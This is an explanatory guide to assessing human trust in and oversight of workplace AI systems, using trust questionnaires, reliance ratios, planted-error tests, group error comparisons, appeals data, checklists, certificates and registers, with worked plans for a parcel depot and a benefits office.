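Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The most widely used one comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's *Foundations for an empirically determined scale of trust in automated systems* (2000). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system".

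Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 ratings. This average can hide the difference between mixed feelings and no opinion. A shift manager who thinks her staffing software forecasts well, but suspects the company of using it against her, might give every statement a 6, which would average 4.3. A new manager with no opinion, who gives every statement a 4, would average 4.0. Despite their similar scores, the new manager needs experience of the software, while the suspicious one needs an honest answer about its purpose.

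In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) asked 1,485 people to watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then complete the questionnaire. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The researchers argue that distrust is more than a lack of trust, since it involves fear and suspicion and leads people to protect themselves. A courier who distrusts her app might photograph every parcel she delivers. Part of the split may come from the wording, because people often answer negative statements differently whatever the subject, but reporting both scores takes no extra effort.

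*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested a trust questionnaire in two studies of 270 people each, who read about systems such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Scores were higher when the system performed well and when it acted with integrity. The researchers then produced a three-statement version, short enough to repeat during normal work. A depot could use it every month to see whether managers' trust falls after a bad software update.

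In those studies, trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. The link with actual behaviour can be much weaker. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the differences in how far people followed an AI system's advice. People with lower scores made more use of the evidence behind the advice. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A fairly low trust score may therefore be a good sign in an overseer.

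Individual trust scores are also hard to interpret. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* that nobody knows how a 5 differs from a 6, or whether that gap equals the one between 4 and 5. A 5 cannot mean the same for a car that might arrive late as for one that might kill its passenger. A target such as "average trust of at least 5" therefore makes little sense. Comparing the same managers' scores before and after a change is more informative, especially if the depot also knows whether the software got better or worse.

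The depot should keep the questionnaire's original wording, because changing a statement can change what it measures. It can add questions about particular worries, such as whether managers expect to get their staff back when the parcels return. Someone outside management should collect the answers, since people may report more trust than they feel if their boss will read what they wrote.

### What people do

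An override rate cannot show whether people overrode the right decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that come closer. To calculate them, an organisation asks a person to decide alone, shows her the AI system's advice and lets her decide again. It also needs to know the right answer. The ratios use only the cases in which her initial answer and the advice differed and one of them was right:

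relative AI reliance = times she was wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ all times she was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times she was right and resisted wrong advice ÷ all times she was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a dispatcher judges whether the goods in each of several hundred loads may travel together. In 100 cases she is wrong at first and the software is right. She switches to the correct answer in 70 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 70/100, or 0.70. In another 40 cases she is right at first and the software is wrong. She keeps her answer in 18 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 18/40, or 0.45. She accepts most of the corrections she needs, but she gives up a correct answer more than half the time when the software is wrong.

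| What she does in the 140 disagreements | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 40 |
| Always accepts the software's answer | 100 |
| Decides case by case, as above | 88 |

The software helps the dispatcher a lot, but the depot would get 12 more right answers if she always accepted its advice. To beat the software while still accepting 70 of its 100 corrections, she would have to reject at least 31 of the 40 wrong recommendations.

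The two ratios also show how well the dispatcher can tell good advice from bad. She switched in 70% of cases when the advice was right and kept her own decision in 45% of cases when it was wrong. Someone who switched at random would switch equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, so their ratios would add up to about 1. The dispatcher's add up to 1.15, so she has some ability to judge the advice, but not much.

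The same sum changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their relative AI reliance averaged 0.30 and their relative self-reliance 0.72. Participants switched in about 30% of cases when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they seem mostly to have been reluctant to change their minds, although the researchers read the 0.72 partly as good judgement. When the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39 and relative self-reliance hardly changed. Average trust also hardly changed (4.45 without highlighting, 4.40 with it), so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

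An organisation that reported only one ratio could easily mislead itself. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. A combined score can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. Yet people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

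The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the software made the same mistake, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the software. A shared mistake does just as much harm to the person affected, so an organisation should count these cases separately. Deciding first may also make people think harder than they do in normal work. There is little to compare a dispatcher's ratios of 0.70 and 0.45 with, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

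### Planted errors

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last: people take over when the system fails, they catch its wrong outputs, or they and the system together do better than either alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects. A depot can test whether managers can take over by switching the software off for an hour on a quiet day. The simplest way to test whether they catch wrong outputs is to plant some, so that the depot knows which outputs are wrong.

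Airports test baggage screeners by having the scanner's software add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. A benefits office could put 30 drafts with a misread payslip among several thousand ordinary ones. If a caseworker corrects 18 of them, she has caught 60%, but with so few tests her long-run rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%. If a whole team caught 60% of 300 tests, the team's rate would plausibly be between about 54% and 65%, so the office will learn more about its procedures than about any one caseworker.

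The office also has to count how often the caseworker changes correct drafts, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should keep the planted errors rare. Half of the advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was wrong by design, which gave the researchers plenty of data. But a caseworker who found that half of her drafts were wrong would soon start to read them all carefully, and the test would no longer show how she normally works.

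It is fair to tell staff that tests take place, but not when. The results should not affect anyone's pay. If a missed error cost a caseworker her bonus, she might start to override every doubtful draft, which would improve her test results but make her real decisions worse.

Testing whether a caseworker notices misread payslips doesn't establish whether she would notice a missing disability allowance. The office can plant several kinds of error, but only kinds that somebody has thought of, so it also needs experienced staff to decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the drafts. When a caseworker corrects an error, someone should check that the correction reaches the payment system.

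### Groups, changing conditions and complaints

A good average can hide a serious problem for one group. Suppose 1,000 people entitled to a benefit apply for it, 200 from an ethnic minority and 800 from the majority. The software drafts approvals for 160 of the minority claimants and 760 of the majority claimants. Caseworkers then correct some of the wrongful refusals.

| Entitled people refused | Minority (200) | Majority (800) |
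|---|---|---|
| In the software's drafts | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| After caseworkers' review | 30 (15%) | 8 (1%) |

Review cut the wrongful refusals from 80 to 38, but caseworkers corrected 80% of the errors against the majority and only 25% of those against the minority. A minority claimant was four times as likely as a majority claimant to be wrongly refused in the drafts, and 15 times as likely after the review. An office that tested only its software, or only its final decisions, would not know that its own staff had widened this relative gap.

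This comparison covers only people who are entitled to the benefit. Cinà and colleagues call it equality of opportunity and contrast it with demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that gets a favourable result, regardless of entitlement. Equality of opportunity is usually more useful for a benefits office because the groups may differ in how many of their members qualify, but the office must find out who was really entitled.

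Conditions also change after a test. A forecasting model that learned from ordinary weeks may forecast poorly before Christmas, during a strike or after a large customer leaves. The depot should report errors separately for such periods and watch the incoming data for changes that could cause errors later. It could agree, for example, that if forecasts miss by more than 15% for three days, managers will approve every move themselves until engineers find the cause.

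Software updates need the same attention. Cinà and colleagues include "non-regressiveness" among the things to monitor, meaning that a new version should not start to fail at what the old one did well. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one 960. The new version may have fixed 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Although it is more accurate, overseers who have learned where the old version fails will check for errors that have been fixed and may miss the new ones.

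Complaints and appeals can reveal errors that no test has covered, but the success rate of appeals is easy to misread. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 20 of them win. The 40% success rate may mean that the office decides badly, or only that people appeal when they have a strong case. If the office reviews a random 100 of the 950 unchallenged refusals and finds 10 mistakes, it can estimate that about 95 people were wrongly refused and did not appeal, almost five times the number who won on appeal.

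The time it takes to correct a decision also matters. An average can hide the worst delays, so the office should also report how long the slowest tenth of appeals take. If half of all appeals take two days but a tenth take more than a month, some people will miss a rent payment before they win.

### Measures from transport and logistics

Cinà and colleagues' review of transport and logistics covers five principles of trustworthy AI. The table gives one of the review's measures for each principle, with an example from a depot.

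| Principle | What to measure | In a depot |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Energy use and carbon emissions | Electricity used to plan a day's routes |
| Robustness | Accuracy when conditions differ from the training data | Forecast errors in the week before Christmas |
| Explainability | How closely an explanation matches what the model does | Whether the forecast changes when the stated reason no longer applies |
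| Fairness | Differences in error rates between groups | Late deliveries in richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Privacy | How much an attacker could learn about individuals | Whether someone could work out a courier's home address |

Researchers have studied some of these principles more than others. Among the review's case studies from the past ten years, 17 dealt with sustainability, 17 with privacy, 12 with robustness, nine with explainability and only five with fairness. None of the 12 studies on freight and supply chains dealt with explainability. Most studies covered one principle or a few, and Cinà and colleagues found none that covered them all. Few described how to keep checking a system after launch.

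Assessing one principle at a time is a problem because improving one can harm another. A smaller model uses less electricity but may forecast worse in unusual weeks. Removing data on workers' age and health protects their privacy but makes it harder to see whether older workers get the heaviest stations. One of the better examples in the review is FairFoody, which assigns food deliveries to couriers in India. Its designers measured both how evenly it spread income among couriers and whether customers still got their meals on time.

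The review's five principles do not include human oversight, so a logistics company could measure everything in the table and still not know whether its shift managers can stop a bad decision.

### Checklists, certificates and registers

In 2020 the European Commission's expert group turned its seven requirements into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Kowald and colleagues describe it as a checklist for organisations to assess their own AI. Its questions include whether overseers have had specific training and whether someone can safely stop the system. These are good questions before a launch, particularly if engineers, managers and overseers have to agree on the answers.

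But the organisation is assessing itself, and an office could truthfully answer yes to both questions even if its caseworkers approved every draft without reading it. Kowald and colleagues note that technical requirements such as accuracy have established tests, while human-centred ones need more judgement. Positive answers on the same checklist may therefore be based on very different evidence.

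ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. Bowes (2026) explains in *Building trust and AI governance* that the standard sets out the processes and controls an organisation needs, without prescribing technical solutions. These processes and controls include assigning clear responsibilities, identifying risks and assessing how the AI affects people. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers that assessment in more detail. Bowes works for TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, and so has an interest in recommending certification, but still warns that such a management system is a "paper tiger" without effective monitoring.

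Before issuing a certificate, an auditor might confirm that a depot has a procedure for reviewing overrides, that a named person is responsible for it and that the review meetings take place. The certificate would not show that the software's forecasts are accurate, that managers catch its mistakes or that workers have reason to trust it. A customer who wants to know these things should ask which sites and systems the certificate covers and request the test results.

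Public algorithm registers are websites where government bodies describe the systems they use. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have national ones. Public bodies use the British template to explain what a tool is for, what data it uses, how people review its output and how someone can appeal. The EU's AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, where public authorities must register their use of them.

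Agencies normally write their own register entries, so a published entry is not necessarily accurate. Its main value is to tell people that a system exists, which Revenue NSW's debtors did not know. An entry would be far more useful if the agency included how many planted errors its caseworkers caught and how appeals ended.

### A plan for a depot's staffing system

Suppose a depot has 12 shift managers and software that every few minutes recommends moving workers between areas. The depot could assess this arrangement as follows.

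1. *Agree on what should happen.* Managers, workers and engineers write down promises that they can test. For example, forecasts should be within 10% of the parcels that arrive, nobody should get a station that is unsafe for them, and a manager should be able to stop a move before anyone starts walking. They also decide in advance which results would lead the depot to restrict the software or switch it off.

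2. *Test the software alone.* For four weeks the depot records the forecasts without acting on them and compares them with the parcels that arrive, keeping ordinary days, peaks and data failures apart. It then tests the moves themselves in a random trial like the one suggested for Amazon.

3. *Test the managers' judgement.* Each manager sees 60 situations from the depot's records and says whether more than 500 parcels will reach her area in the next half hour. She then sees the software's forecast and answers again. The depot knows what really happened, so it can calculate both reliance ratios from the 720 pairs of answers and count the mistakes that managers and software share.

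4. *Plant errors in live work.* Over two months, a test coordinator adds 60 bad recommendations, such as sending people away just before a lorry is due, or giving a heavy station to someone with a back injury. If a manager accepts one, the coordinator cancels it before anyone moves. The depot also checks a sample of the real recommendations that managers refuse, to see how many were sound.

5. *Follow the overrides.* For every tenth refusal, someone records the manager's reason, whether events proved her right, how long the refusal took to reach the floor and whether anybody reversed it. If the software recalculates every three minutes and a refusal takes five, managers do not have working control.

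6. *Look at what happens to workers.* The depot compares heavy shifts, injuries and the number of moves by age, sex and type of contract. Some groups will be too small for firm conclusions, so it also has to talk to the people in them.

7. *Ask how people feel.* Managers answer the three-statement questionnaire every month, and the full one, with separate scores for trust and distrust, twice a year. Workers may never see the software, so their questions should be about the company, such as whether it would listen if they said a station was too heavy.

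8. *Put the results together and act on them.* If managers trust the software highly but miss most of the planted errors at peak times, a campaign to build trust would make things worse. The depot might instead require their approval for every peak-time move and show the lorry schedule beside each recommendation. If managers catch most errors but still distrust the software, more training in spotting errors will not help, and the depot should find out what they think the software is for.

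The depot should repeat the software tests and the planted errors after each major update and when many managers are new. The whole plan takes months and a lot of managers' time. A small depot could start with the forecasts, the planted errors and the overrides, since these are the most likely to reveal a danger that needs fixing at once.

### What changes for a benefits office

The right answer is easier to establish in a benefits office than at the depot, because the law and the claimant's documents usually determine who is entitled to what. Two experienced caseworkers who have not seen the draft can work it out. If they disagree, a rule needs clarifying, and the office should not count either answer as an error.

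A planted error in a depot might waste a worker's time, but one that slipped through in a benefits office could stop someone's rent money. The office should therefore use invented claimants or hold back every test case until someone has checked it. It can measure the reliance ratios on old files whose outcomes it has since verified.

An office that handles claims should spend much more of its assessment budget than a depot would on comparing errors between groups and checking refusals that nobody challenged. A depot's shift manager sees within the hour that her area is short of people, but an office loses track of claimants who give up. The office could also ask advice charities about people who never finished an application, because its own records contain no decision in those cases that it could review.

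Questions about trust should be about the office, since claimants rarely deal with the software directly. The most useful question may be whether claimants think the office would correct a mistake they reported. People who have just received money will tend to answer more favourably than people who have just been refused, so the office should report the two groups separately and ask some claimants before they know the result.

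Claimants cannot choose another benefits office, so someone independent, such as an auditor or ombudsman, should run the planted-error tests and reopen the sample of refusals. The office should publish the results, including the bad ones, where claimants and their advisers can find them.
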